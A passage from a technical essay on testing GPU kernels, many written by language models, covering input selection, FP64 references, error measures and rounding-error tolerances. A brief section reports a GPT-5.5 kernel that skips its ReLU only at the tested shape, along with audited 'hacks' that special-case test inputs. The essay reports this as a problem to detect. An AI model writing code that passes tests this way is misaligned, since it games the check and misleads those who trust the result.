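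- It fills the unused positions with the wrong number. In a softmax they have to hold minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. If they hold 0, each one adds 1 to the sum of exponentials.

*Measuring the Checker* injected 1,735 detectable faults of this general kind, such as deleted bounds checks and skipped final steps, and KernelBench's official inputs missed 22.9% of them. They missed 8.7% of simple arithmetic faults, such as a plus turned into a minus. The paper attributes the difference to the benchmark's aligned sizes, which leave no remainder. Rescaling the input values, as *KernelBench-Verified* does, doesn't change the sizes, so it can't expose faults that only appear when there is a remainder.

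Test sizes are easier to choose for generated code because models apparently reuse familiar block sizes instead of fitting them to the task. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked language models for CUDA kernels at ten input sizes, from small to large, and stated the size in each prompt. For matrix multiplication, three tiling values covered up to 78% of the kernels. Familiar block sizes are usually powers of two, and an odd input size such as 1,025 leaves a remainder when divided by any of these.

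### Code written for the tested shape

The GPT-5.5 kernel that skips the ReLU does so only when the input is 4,096 × 393,216, the shape in the task. For any other shape, it runs a correct kernel. Varying the shape while keeping the values positive would miss the shortcut, as would trying negative values only at other shapes. Tests therefore need to include unusual values at the task's own shape.

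*KernelBench-Verified* deliberately keeps the original shapes. It treats specialisation to one shape as a legitimate CUDA optimization, because known sizes let a kernel fix its loop bounds and load several numbers at a time, but it considers a kernel that depends on the values of the test inputs to have failed to compute the function. Scaling Intelligence Lab also meant to allow specialisation to a shape when it gave each KernelBench task only one. On this view, rejecting a specialised kernel because it fails at another shape is a false rejection.

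That argument holds if the task asks for one shape, but the shape need not be convenient. If the task specifies rows of 1,025 elements, the kernel can specialise fully for that size and must still handle the remainder correctly. Such a shape makes aligned loads harder, though, so the measured speeds are less informative about the round sizes that many real models use. If the kernel will run on many shapes, the tester should test many and put that requirement in the contract. Hiding the shape from the model also works against shortcuts. When *KernelBench-Verified* removed the test inputs and dimensions from its prompts and regenerated the four kernels that its code audit had confirmed as hacks, the shortcuts disappeared.

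### Seeded bugs and seven input strategies

Sarkar's two studies of June 2026 measure how much the choice of inputs matters. Both use a corpus of small kernels in which Sarkar wrote the faults, modelling them on mistakes that language models are known to make. Because the faulty kernels are not samples of model output, the results show which kinds of fault a test catches, but not how often generated code is wrong.

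The first study, *The Correctness Illusion*, began with 15 correct and 9 faulty kernels. The faults include a missing square root in a normalisation, a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it, and an attention kernel without its scale factor of 1/√D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares. For each test, the fuzzer drew a shape from a list of ordinary and awkward sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, and compared the kernel's output with an FP64 reference. It flagged all 9 faulty kernels and none of the 15 correct ones. With one more kernel of each kind, it flagged all 10 faulty kernels and none of the 16 correct ones on five types of GPU.

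Some of Sarkar's faulty kernels would probably fail a fixed-shape check, although Sarkar presents them all as ones that would pass. For example, a GELU without its factor of 0.5 returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1, which fails even at a tolerance of 10⁻². In Sarkar's second study, every input strategy, including one with only ordinary shapes, always caught this fault and four others.

The stronger evidence comes from a softmax that fills its unused positions with 0. It failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed sizes, but none of 10 tests with only ordinary sizes (128, 256 and 512), because those sizes leave no unused positions. At the mixed-size failure rate, 5 random mixed-size tests would all miss the fault about 6% of the time, and 30 would almost never all miss it.

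The second study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compares seven methods of generating inputs. It tests each method 8 times on each of the 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels. A method's recall is the share of its 80 runs on faulty kernels that the check flagged.

| Strategy | What it changes | Recall | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial values | Mixes in zeros, tiny, huge and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |
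| Injected values | Replaces 5% of elements with NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary shapes | Uses sizes 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| FP32 only | Uses one number format | 74% | 0% |
| FP16 only | Uses one number format | 74% | 2% |
| Default | Mixes ordinary and boundary sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Regular shapes | Uses sizes 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |

The adversarial strategy's 99%, the highest score, is weak evidence that it detects faults, because the check flagged any output that contained a NaN, even if the reference returned a NaN in the same place. Almost every kernel passes a NaN in its input on to its output, so the check flagged faulty and correct kernels alike. For the same reason, the 94% false positive rate doesn't show that large finite values are harmful. Sarkar attributes the false positives to the NaN rule and recommends boundary shapes for the automatic pass-or-fail decision.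 Non-finite inputs belong in a separate test with its own rule for what counts as correct.

Boundary shapes caught faults in only 5 more of the 80 runs than the default mix did, a difference too small to rank the two with confidence. They differed more clearly from regular shapes on the two softmax faults. Regular shapes caught neither fault in any run, while boundary shapes caught one in all 8 runs and the other in 5 of the 8.

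Very small sizes can also hide faults. Tests with boundary shapes caught the attention kernel that omits its scale factor in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for the default mix. At D = 1, the scale factor is 1, so omitting it changes nothing. Similarly, a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it is correct when the sum has only one term. A good test set therefore needs both small and ordinary sizes.

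Even when a test runs the faulty code, the input values affect whether the error is noticeable. Suppose the softmax that fills unused positions with 0 rounds a row of 1,025 elements up to 2,048. With inputs uniform between −10 and 10, the exponentials of the real elements add up to about 1.1 million, and the 1,023 unused positions add 1,023. That changes the result by 0.1%, too little to notice in weights of this size. With inputs near −200, the unused positions contribute practically the whole sum, and the output becomes zero.

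### A test set for softmax

The following tests are for a softmax along the rows of an FP32 matrix. The task's matrix is 4,096 × 1,024, but the contract requires the kernel to work for other shapes too. The average softmax output is about 0.001, so a kernel that returns all zeros fails at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

| Shape | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 1,024 | Standard normal | Dense values of both signs expose wrong indices, wrong constants and most arithmetic faults |
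| 4,096 × 1,024 | Alternate rows uniform between −201 and −200 and between 200 and 201 | The kernel has to subtract the row maximum, and a shortcut that applies only at the task's shape meets unusual values there |
| 37 × 1,025 | The same two kinds of row | The last block has one valid element, and unused positions filled with 0 ruin the negative rows |
| 37 × 1,025 | Standard normal, with the last element of each row set to 8 | The last element holds more than half the weight, so leaving it out of the sum causes a large error |
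| 5 × 7 | Standard normal | Each row is shorter than the group of 32 threads that a GPU runs together |

The fourth input also tests kernels that read a row in blocks and keep a running maximum. Such a kernel must rescale its running sum whenever the maximum rises, and Sarkar's corpus includes an attention kernel that omits this step. Placing the largest value at the end guarantees that the maximum rises in the last block.

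A correct kernel should pass on all five inputs. The exponentials are positive, so their sum can't cancel, and subtracting the maximum from numbers near ±200 introduces no rounding error because the numbers are close together. The tester should still confirm this with at least two correct kernels before using the set in a reward.

The tester should generate new random values for every evaluation. The odd sizes should also vary, for example between 1,025 and 1,055, so that an optimizer can't learn a fixed list. If the task allows specialisation to one shape, the tester can change that shape to 4,093 × 1,025 and run all the value patterns on it.

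Matrix multiplication needs different test values. Large inputs should all have the same sign, and mixed-sign inputs should stay near a scale of 1. The inner dimension, which sets the length of each sum, should be odd, and so should the output dimensions. The large last value then goes at the end of the inner dimension in both matrices.

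## Choosing the reference and the measure of error

Good test inputs make a faulty kernel return a wrong output. To recognise that output as wrong, the tester has to choose a reference program that supplies the correct values and a way to measure how far the output is from them.

### Two errors in one comparison

Kernel tests usually take PyTorch's output in the kernel's own format as the reference, but that output contains rounding error too. If v is the exact value, k the kernel's output and r the reference's output, then

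k − r = (k − v) − (r − v)

so the check measures the kernel's error minus the reference's error. Shi gives an example from the gradient of RMSNorm in BF16.

| Source | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 calculation | about 0.00146491 | |
| Liger-Kernel's kernel | 0.00146484 | −0.00000007 |
| PyTorch in BF16 | 0.0018158 | +0.00035 |

The kernel returned the BF16 number closest to the FP64 value. PyTorch's result is 46 BF16 steps higher, an error of 24%. A fused kernel usually keeps its intermediate results in FP32 and rounds once at the end, whereas a chain of BF16 PyTorch operations rounds after each one. With PyTorch as the reference, assert_close allows a difference of about 0.00004 here. The difference is nine times larger than that, so the accurate kernel fails, while a kernel that reproduced PyTorch's error would pass.

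This happens often. In Shi's tests, PyTorch's defaults flagged 24% of correct Liger runs, including every FP16 and BF16 run of RMSNorm. The defaults also flagged all 480 runs of correct kernels from vLLM, a library for running language models.

A same-precision reference can also hide a downgrade. An older Liger kernel kept the result of a linear layer in the input format instead of FP32. Shi tested the versions before and after the fix on 200 inputs, with tolerances tuned beforehand on ordinary inputs. With PyTorch as the reference, the check rejected the old version and accepted the fixed one on only one input, and it rejected the fixed version on 101. Presumably the PyTorch reference rounds at the same point as the old kernel. With an FP64 reference, the check rejected the old version and accepted the fixed one on 65 inputs, but it still rejected the fixed version on 82. A better reference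 removes the reference's own error, but the tester still has to decide how much error to allow in the kernel.

### What an FP64 reference costs

The unit roundoff of FP64 is 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so an FP64 reference's error is negligible for most tasks. The tester should generate the inputs in the task's format and then convert them to FP64 for the reference. If the reference gets the original FP64 numbers and the kernel gets rounded copies, the kernel's measured error will include the tester's rounding. The tester should also look for explicit casts in the reference program, because a cast to FP32 loses precision even when the inputs are FP64. PyTorch's TF32 settings don't affect FP64 arithmetic.

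An FP16 task doesn't need an FP64 reference. *CUDA-L2* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to write FP16 matrix multiplications, compares them with an FP32 multiplication on the CPU. For an FP32 task, an FP32 reference would bring back the original problem, because it would be no more precise than the task itself.

Shi's references, which calculate error bounds as well as FP64 values, took a median of 11 milliseconds to build, or 21 milliseconds including the comparison. The kernels took between 0.09 and 0.17 milliseconds. Building a reference therefore takes much longer than running a kernel once, but a speed reward already requires compiling each candidate and timing it over many runs. If a candidate takes 5 milliseconds per run, 100 timed runs take half a second. The tester can also reuse one reference output for all candidates tested on the same inputs.

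Memory is a bigger problem for the largest tasks. The input and output of KernelBench's long softmax together take about 13 gigabytes in FP32 and 26 in FP64, not counting intermediate results. Calculating the reference on the CPU saves GPU memory but takes longer.

### When the exact value is the wrong target

As the GEGLU case showed, a kernel's closeness to the exact value can't establish whether it reproduces a given implementation, including its rounding steps. Shi's tests include a similar fix to RMSNorm, which moved the FP32 casts to where the original implementation has them. A tuned tolerance distinguished the versions before and after the fix on 152 of 160 inputs with PyTorch as the reference, but on only 91 with FP64.

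Some users need outputs to match exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reconstructs the behaviour of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, and requires outputs to agree byte for byte on every input. The only useful reference for that purpose is cuBLAS itself, including its rounding errors.

Tolerances can also fail for operations that select elements. Suppose a kernel computes two scores, 0.50001 and 0.50002, and the contract lets it store them in BF16. Both become 0.5, so the kernel may pick either one as the maximum, while the FP64 reference always picks the second. If the output is the position of the maximum, no reasonable tolerance covers the difference. *MetaKernelBench* changes such problems so that small errors don't affect the selection.

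### References that fail their own tolerance

*Measuring the Checker* needed a correct CUDA version of each KernelBench problem before it could inject faults. For two of the 50 whole-network problems, no version passed. Their FP32 references differed from the same programs in FP64 by more than the tolerance of 10⁻² allows.

| Problem | Violations | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2ReturnY | 352 positions | It takes exponentials of running sums that have no upper limit, and outputs reach 10²⁰ |
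| UNetSoftmax | 9,379 positions, with errors up to 0.74 | It repeatedly feeds a softmax into batch normalisation |

An exponential turns an absolute error in its argument into a relative error in its result, so an error of 0.01 in the argument changes the result by about 1%. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Softmax outputs often vary very little, so this division magnifies both the values and their errors, by up to about 316 times with PyTorch's default settings. In UNetSoftmax, the rejected CUDA version was closer to the FP32 reference than that reference was to its own result in FP64.

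*Measuring the Checker* concludes that no FP32 implementation can be judged on these problems. This is certainly true with the official references, but it may be too strong for Mamba2ReturnY. The developers of the original code call this way of summing unstable, and a kernel with a more stable method might stay close to the FP64 result. The FP32 reference would probably reject such a kernel because its more accurate results would differ from the reference's, but an FP64 reference could accept it.

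*KernelBench-Verified* includes hidden tests for both problems. Its filter removes an input only if the reference returns an error, an infinity or a NaN, so it keeps an input whose reference output is 10²⁰, which is finite in FP32. Running each reference in FP32 and FP64 and comparing the outputs under the benchmark's tolerance would have exposed both problems.

### Setup mistakes that look like faulty kernels

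PyTorch gives each new layer random weights. If the tester doesn't reset the random seed between creating the reference and creating the candidate, the two get different weights. Agarwal and colleagues made this mistake and measured errors of 140% on three convolution kernels that were correct to BF16 rounding. An error of this size is a clue that the weights differ. If two outputs are unrelated but have the same typical size and mean zero, the norm of their difference is √2 times the norm of either, an error of 141%.

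Resetting the seed immediately before creating each model fixes the problem if both programs create the same layers in the same order. Copying the weights from one model to the other is safer, because a candidate may create its layers in a different order.

A reference that runs in TF32 without warning, as PyTorch's convolutions do by default, causes smaller errors that are harder to recognise. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared matrix multiplications with FP64 results and found errors of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ of the output's scale in TF32, and 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ in full FP32. KernelBench's FP32 tolerance allows an error of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for an output of 1. With a TF32 reference, the check could therefore reject a kernel that computes in FP32 as required, and accept one that breaks this requirement by rounding its inputs to TF32 as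 the reference does.

A tester can time one program as the baseline and take the correct values from another. A tester who times against a TF32 baseline, as *KernelBench-Verified* does, should turn TF32 off before computing the reference output, or compute that output in FP64.

Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement mistakes in 19 experiments, including two that had hidden real speedups. They found four of the ten by running a hand-written, correct kernel through the whole process.

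### Five measures on one vector

Suppose the correct output is the vector (100, 10, 1, 0.000977), stored in BF16. The last element is 2⁻¹⁰. The table compares it with five other outputs, using these measures:

- the elementwise rule, with atol and rtol both at 10⁻²;
- the largest relative error, which is the largest value of |k − r| / |r|;
- the norm error, ‖k − r‖ / ‖r‖, with the Frobenius norm;
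- the largest distance in units in the last place (ULPs), which counts the steps between neighbouring BF16 numbers;
- cosine similarity, the dot product of k and r divided by the product of their norms, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Output | Elementwise rule | Largest relative error | Norm error | Largest ULP distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every element one step too high | passes | 0.0078 | 0.0050 | 1 | 0.99999999 |
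| 100 becomes 101 | passes | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 2 | 0.9999995 |
| 1 becomes 2 | fails | 1 | 0.00995 | 128 | 0.99995 |
| 0.000977 becomes 0 | passes | 1 | 0.00001 | 14,976 | 1.0000000 |
| Every element 25% too high | fails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 | 1 |

**The elementwise rule** accepts the lost small element because atol is ten times as large as the element. It also doesn't limit how many elements can be slightly wrong, so an output passes even if every element's error is just within the allowance.

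**The largest relative error** detects the lost element, but it also rejects correct kernels when a result is close to zero. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of a choice model for humanitarian aid, compared a TF32 run with a reference on 100,000 rows. The largest absolute difference was 0.0485 and the largest relative error was 101, so the element with that relative error must have had a reference value below 0.0005. The problem was widespread in this case, since only 51.4% of the rows were within 10⁻³, but one can't tell that from the largest relative error alone.

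A reference value of exactly zero makes the relative error infinite unless the tester adds a minimum to the denominator. Agarwal and colleagues first used a minimum of 10⁻¹², and three correct convolutions appeared to have relative errors of 10¹¹. An error of 0.1 on a single element whose reference value is zero is enough to produce that figure.

In a small vector that contains 100 and 1, the norm error is the same whether 100 becomes 101 or 1 becomes 2, although the second change doubles the element. In a large output, the norm error can stay small even when thousands of elements are wrong. If a kernel leaves one row of a 4096 × 4096 output at zero and all rows have similar norms, the norm error is about 1/64, or 0.016, which is below the limit of 0.02 that Agarwal and colleagues use. The missing row would exceed their second limit, on the largest error, but the doubled element would not.

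**ULP distance** adapts to the number format. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) describes a validator that measures it in the output's format and records it alongside the absolute and relative errors. On an FP32 task, storing a result in FP16 can move it by up to 4,096 FP32 steps, which makes the downgrade easy to detect. Results near zero are again a problem, because even a correct kernel can be many steps off. In the earlier mean-zero dot product with 4,096 terms, a correct FP32 kernel had a typical error of 0.00007, which is about 600,000 steps if the exact result is 0.001.

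**Cosine similarity** ignores scale errors. A GELU kernel without its factor of 0.5 returns twice the correct output and still scores 1. It is also nearly useless for detecting precision downgrades. Rounding the inputs of the mean-zero dot product to FP16 gives a norm error of about 0.0003, which lowers the cosine similarity by at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. This is less than the gap between 1 and the next smaller FP32 number.

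A check needs a limit on the largest error to catch isolated faults and a limit on the average error to catch precision downgrades, which make many elements slightly worse.

### CANN Bench's precision standard

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, set limits of both kinds for code written for Huawei's Ascend processors. They compute the reference in FP64 on a CPU and round it to the output's format. For each element they then calculate

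e = |k − r| / (|r| + 10⁻⁷)

An output passes at once if the mean of e is below a limit τ and the largest e is below 10τ.

| Format | Mean limit τ | Maximum limit 10τ | Small-value region | Absolute error that counts there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 0.0098 | below 2⁻¹¹ | above 2⁻¹⁶ |
| BF16 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 | 0.078 | below 2⁻⁸ | above 2⁻¹⁶ |
| FP32 | 2⁻¹³ ≈ 0.00012 | 0.0012 | below 2⁻¹⁴ | above 2⁻³⁰ |

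For FP16 and BF16, τ is twice the unit roundoff. For FP32 it is 2,048 times the unit roundoff, but the limit on the mean error is still tight enough to detect FP16 storage. Rounding ordinary FP32 results to FP16 gives a mean relative error between 0.00012 and 0.00024, depending on their leading digits. The largest relative error is at most 0.0005, so the limit on the largest error would miss this downgrade on its own.

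If an output exceeds these limits, the checker looks at where the individual failures are. Any failure on an ordinary value rejects the kernel. Failures are excusable only in two regions near zero:

- In the small-value region, the checker counts elements whose absolute error exceeds the limit in the last column.
- In the cancellation region, which for FP32 covers reference values from 2⁻¹⁴ to 2⁻⁸ where the kernel's output is also below 2⁻⁸, it counts elements whose relative error exceeds 10τ.

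The checker also counts errors the same way in a CPU run of the reference in the task's own precision. In each region, the kernel may have at most twice as many errors as the CPU run, or at most two if the CPU run has none. The CPU run measures how difficult the input is, while the FP64 result remains the target.

The wording can let a precision downgrade pass. An output can exceed the mean limit without any single element exceeding the maximum. Read literally, the rule doesn't treat this as a failure for ordinary values, so the output can still pass if it meets the limits near zero. A tester who adopts the standard should also fail any output that exceeds the mean limit for ordinary values.

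The fixed regions also cause the checker to accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. In BF16, the correct values for the long softmax are near 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, all in the small-value region. An output of all zeros is off by less than the limit of 2⁻¹⁶ everywhere, so the checker counts no errors and accepts it. In FP32, the limit of 2⁻³⁰ is small enough to reject those zeros.

The mean-zero dot product shows the opposite mistake. If the correct FP32 kernel has its typical error of 0.00007 on an element whose exact value is 0.03, the relative error is 0.0023. That exceeds the maximum of 0.0012, and 0.03 lies above the cancellation region, so the checker rejects the kernel. A kernel that sums in blocks would have a smaller error and might pass. Gao and colleagues let a task's author relax the limits, and recommend going no higher than ten times the default. Relaxing them would make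 such rejections rarer but not eliminate them, because the cancellation region depends only on the size of the result, while a sum's rounding error depends on the size and number of its terms.

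## Deriving a tolerance from rounding-error analysis

Rounding-error analysis uses the number format, the operations and the test inputs to calculate a limit on the error that a correct kernel can make. It works from the terms of a sum rather than its result. The tester can calculate the limit separately for each output element, without running any kernel.

### Two bounds for a dot product

Suppose a kernel computes the dot product s = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ and returns ŝ. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic assumes that each multiplication or addition returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in magnitude. Each product then goes through at most n roundings, one in the multiplication and up to n − 1 in the additions. Even if every rounding is as large as possible and pushes in the same direction, the total error satisfies

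|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|), with γₙ = nu / (1 − nu)

Here n is the number of terms and u is the unit roundoff of the format in which the kernel multiplies and adds. The bound scales with the sum of the absolute values of the products, not with the result, so it stays wide when large terms cancel. It holds for any order of summation, provided nu is below 1 and nothing overflows or underflows. In FP32, nu reaches 1 at about 17 million terms, but with an FP16 running total it reaches 1 at 2,048 terms.

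Rounding errors rarely all push the same way. In 2019 Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary published an analysis that treats the relative rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. In the form that Shi gives, it replaces γₙ with

exp(λ√n u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n u

and the new bound holds with a probability of at least

1 − 2n exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2)

The tester chooses the confidence factor λ. A larger λ gives a wider bound and a smaller chance that a correct kernel exceeds it. The bound grows with √n instead of n because errors with random signs partly cancel. Later work weakened the independence assumption to require only that each error have mean zero given the errors before it.

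Even the weaker assumption is an idealization. A kernel that gets the same input twice normally makes exactly the same rounding errors, so the probability comes from a model of those errors, not from variation between runs. The model fails on inputs such as a tensor of identical values, where the same rounding error can recur thousands of times with the same sign.

### The bounds for 4,096 terms

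The earlier example of a dot product with 4,096 standard normal entries shows how much the two bounds differ. The figures for this example, like the earlier ones, are direct calculations and should be recomputed before use.

- The average absolute product is 2/π, or about 0.64, so the 4,096 absolute products add up to about 2,608.
- In FP32, nu is 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. The worst-case bound is therefore about 0.64.
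- √n u is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.0000038. The probabilistic bound is therefore about 0.01 × λ.

Rounding the inputs to FP16 gives a typical error of about 0.02, roughly 30 times smaller than the worst-case bound, so a check built on that bound would accept the downgrade on every element. With the probabilistic bound, whether the check accepts the downgrade depends on λ.

| λ | Chance that a correct kernel exceeds the bound | Bound | Elements that fail with FP16 inputs |
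|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guarantee | 0.010 | 60% |
| 5.2 | at most 1% for one element | 0.052 | 0.6% |
| 6.8 | at most one in a million for one element | 0.067 | 0.03% |
| 8.9 | at most one in a million for a 4096 × 4096 output | 0.088 | 0.0003% |

The formula gives no guarantee until λ exceeds about 4.2, so a tester can't use the limit of 0.01 by itself. At λ = 8.9, about 40 of the 17 million elements in a 4096 × 4096 output would exceed the bound. That is enough to reject the kernel, but a smaller output might contain no such element, and if the errors were slightly smaller, every element would pass.

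When the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, a downgrade to FP16 passes the check. The absolute products add up to only 1,024, so the bound at λ = 8.9 is 0.035. Rounding the inputs to FP16 causes a typical error of 0.006, and the largest of 17 million such errors is about 0.03, still below the bound.

### What exceeding a bound proves

A tester can still use a loose bound to reject kernels. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) propose VERNA, a system that would test linear-algebra kernels against error bounds that have machine-checked proofs. They argue that exceeding a proved bound is a reason to reject a kernel, but that staying within it isn't enough to accept one, because worst-case bounds are often loose. In the dot product, an error of 1 shows that the kernel did something other than multiply and add in FP32. An error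 of 0.02 is possible in principle with FP32 arithmetic, but it is also typical of FP16 inputs.

The argument for rejecting a kernel that exceeds the bound depends on the bound's assumptions. Fountoulakis and colleagues have formalized bounds under the standard model, without overflow or underflow, but they leave to future work the question of when a compiled kernel's arithmetic meets those conditions. A correct kernel can exceed the bound because it runs on a GPU unit that truncates instead of rounding to nearest, or because it uses Strassen's algorithm, which doesn't simply add up n products.

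Their audit of a public competition shows both the strength and the weakness of a tolerance that grows with the size of the problem. Entrants wrote fast kernels for QR factorization, which splits a matrix A into an orthogonal matrix Q and an upper triangular matrix R. For a matrix with n rows and columns, the checker required that

‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20nε‖A‖₁ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100nε

where ε is 2⁻²³ and ‖·‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values. The winning entry ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's QR routine. Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the five top entries on 1,050 test cases from the organizers' own generator. Each entry failed on between 3 and 357 cases, while the baseline passed them all. The tolerances were therefore wide enough for a sound FP32 routine on these inputs and still exposed every one of the leading entries.

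But when the baseline's inputs were rounded to BF16, the checker still accepted 431 of the 1,050 results. Many of these probably passed because the tolerance grows in proportion to n, the number of rows. If A has normally distributed entries, rounding it to BF16 gives a residual of about 0.0017 × ‖A‖₁ at any size. The tolerance is 0.0006 × ‖A‖₁ for 256 rows and 0.0024 × ‖A‖₁ for 1,024. Above roughly 700 rows, the tolerance exceeds the residual, so the result can pass even though A has lost two thirds of its significand bits.

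### Why FP32 errors stay far below the bounds

A kernel that adds the 4,096 products from left to right in FP32 has a typical error of 0.00007. The worst-case bound is nearly 9,000 times larger, and the probabilistic bound is about 140 times larger even at λ = 1.

Most of the gap comes from the sum of absolute products. Both bounds treat every addition as if the running total had already reached 2,608, but mean-zero terms partly cancel, so the total's typical size after k terms is only √k, or about 64 at the end. Using these running totals instead of 2,608 lowers the probabilistic figure from 0.01 to 0.00017. The rest of the gap remains because a typical rounding error is less than half the maximum.

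The tester can't put the running totals into the bound, because the contract allows any order of summation. A kernel that added all the positive products first would reach a running total of about 1,300 before the negative products reduced it. No practical kernel sorts its products this way, but a bound that covers every permitted order must include this one.

Higham and Mary derived sharper bounds in 2020 by treating the data as random as well. If the terms are independent with mean zero, the factor of √n disappears, and the bound is a constant times u times the sum of the absolute products. In the example, u times that sum is 0.00016, close to the actual error. The constant depends on how confident the tester wants to be. Even a constant of 50 would give a limit of 0.008, and the error from rounding the inputs to FP16 would exceed that on about two thirds of the elements.

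Mean-zero inputs help detect downgrades because they produce small results and justify a much tighter limit. The tester draws the inputs to the first operation and so knows their distribution, but this may not hold for later operations. If a task applies ReLU and then a second matrix multiplication, the inputs to the second multiplication are never negative, so the sharper bound no longer applies to it.

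### Three rules in use

Several projects use simple formulas based on this analysis instead of calculating the sum of absolute products for every element.

Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark of 722 kernels for coding agents, use the ordinary tolerance rule with fixed values for each precision, but raise atol to at least

ε√ℓ × (largest reference value)

where ε is the machine epsilon of the accumulation format and ℓ is the number of terms summed into each output element. A second condition limits the norm of the whole error to rtol times the norm of the reference, because many errors that each pass can still add up.

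AMD's proposal for aiter, its library of AI kernels, takes the formats of the computation, the output and the running total into account, with unit roundoffs u_c, u_o and u_acc:

rtol = f × max(u_c, u_o, K × u_acc)

atol = f × M × max(u_c, 2u_o, K × u_acc)

Here K is the length of the reduction, M is the largest reference value rounded down to a power of two, and f is a safety factor. The formula follows the worst case, since it grows with K rather than √K.

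Shah and Shrestha's verifier tests reductions with a tolerance of about 4ε√N × scale, where N is the length of the reduction. They point out that a tester can apply such a rule to a new operation without earlier runs of correct kernels. The √N comes from theory, but they calibrated the tolerance model on six kernels of their own. In their calibration, the tolerance was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ relative to the reference, as the formula gives for N = 4,096. This was 110 times the error of a correct kernel and 76 times smaller than the error at which they counted a kernel as wrong.

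The table shows the three rules applied to the FP32 multiplication with 4,096-term sums and normally distributed inputs. The largest of the 17 million outputs is about 350, and the rule from Shah and Shrestha uses this value as its scale.

| Rule | Allowance for an element of size 64 | Elements that fail with FP16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| HPCAgent-Bench, minimum atol alone | 0.0027 | 89% |
| 4ε√N × scale | 0.011 | 57% |
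| aiter with f = 1 | 0.078 | 0.02% |

A correct left-to-right kernel should pass all three, since its largest error over the whole output is about 0.001. The aiter rule still detects the downgrade at f = 1, but at f = 2 nearly every element would pass. HPCAgent-Bench's allowance is larger than the table shows, because it also includes rtol times the reference value.

The two rules with a square root are tighter than the probabilistic bound because they use the largest output, 350, instead of the sum of absolute products, 2,608. This works for a large matrix of outputs, where some values will be large, but it can fail for a task that returns a single number. If 4,096 normal products cancel to 0.001, HPCAgent-Bench's minimum atol is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, while a correct kernel is typically off by 0.00007. The kernel then passes only if the fixed part of the tolerance is large enough.

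Budanaz and colleagues ran into cancellation on some of the inputs they inherited, where no tolerance could accept harmless reorderings and still reject wrong outputs. They repaired the inputs of 201 of the 494 kernels they adapted from other benchmarks, though not necessarily all for this reason. Changing the inputs is the right remedy because a tolerance loose enough to accept every harmless reordering would also accept wrong kernels.

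All three rules also depend on the format of the running total, and for a speed reward the tester has to take that format from the contract. If the rule used the kernel's own format, switching to an FP16 total would raise HPCAgent-Bench's minimum atol from 0.0027 to about 22.

### How numoracle builds its bounds

A formula for a single sum doesn't cover a kernel that normalises a row, applies an exponential and multiplies the result by a matrix. Shi wrote a tool called numoracle that carries the error analysis through all the operations of a task. It works in four steps.

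1. **Annotated reference.** The tester writes the operation much as in PyTorch and adds the precision plan's entries to each call as arguments.
2. **Error carried through each operation.** The tool computes every intermediate value v in FP64 and keeps a record of the error that a correct kernel could have made by that point. Part of the record is a fixed allowance, and the rest consists of rounding errors with mean zero. A rounding adds an error of up to about u|v|. A multiplication scales the errors of each factor by the size of the other, and a smooth function scales them by its slope, plus a fixed allowance for its curvature and for the inaccuracy of the library routine.
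3. **A bound for each output element.** The kernel's output must be within B = D + min(W, λR) of the FP64 value. D is the fixed part. W is the total of the random errors if they are all as large as possible and have the same sign. R is their combined size if unrelated errors partly cancel, so that their squares add up.
4. **Rounding-interval check.** For an output stored in a low-precision format, the tool also takes the range of values that the kernel could have had just before the final rounding. It rounds both ends of the range, and the stored output must lie between them.

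The factor λ is √(2 ln(8N/p)), where N is the number of output elements in the call and p is the permitted probability of a false rejection. The default p is one in a million. With 17 million outputs, λ is about 8.1, and the bound for the FP32 dot product is about 0.08, close to Higham and Mary's. The error from rounding the inputs to FP16 would exceed this bound on roughly one element in 50,000.

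The rounding-interval check catches errors that the bound lets through. Suppose the exact result is 1.904 and the task stores it in BF16, where the nearest numbers on either side are 1.8984 and 1.9063. A correct kernel rounds to 1.9063. A kernel that truncates returns 1.8984, which is off by 0.0056 but passes because the bound allows about 0.0074 for the final rounding. If the value before rounding was between 1.9039 and 1.9041, however, both ends of that range round to 1.9063, so the interval check rejects 1.8984.

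The tool also has to account for errors that are not independent. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by 1 + 3 × 2⁻⁹ in BF16 and adding up the results. BF16 can't represent that number, so the kernel rounds it once, with an error of 2⁻⁹, and uses the rounded value 4,096 times, which makes the total error exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent gives a limit of 1.42, which rejects every correct kernel. numoracle records that the errors all come from the same rounding, and its bound is 17.1.

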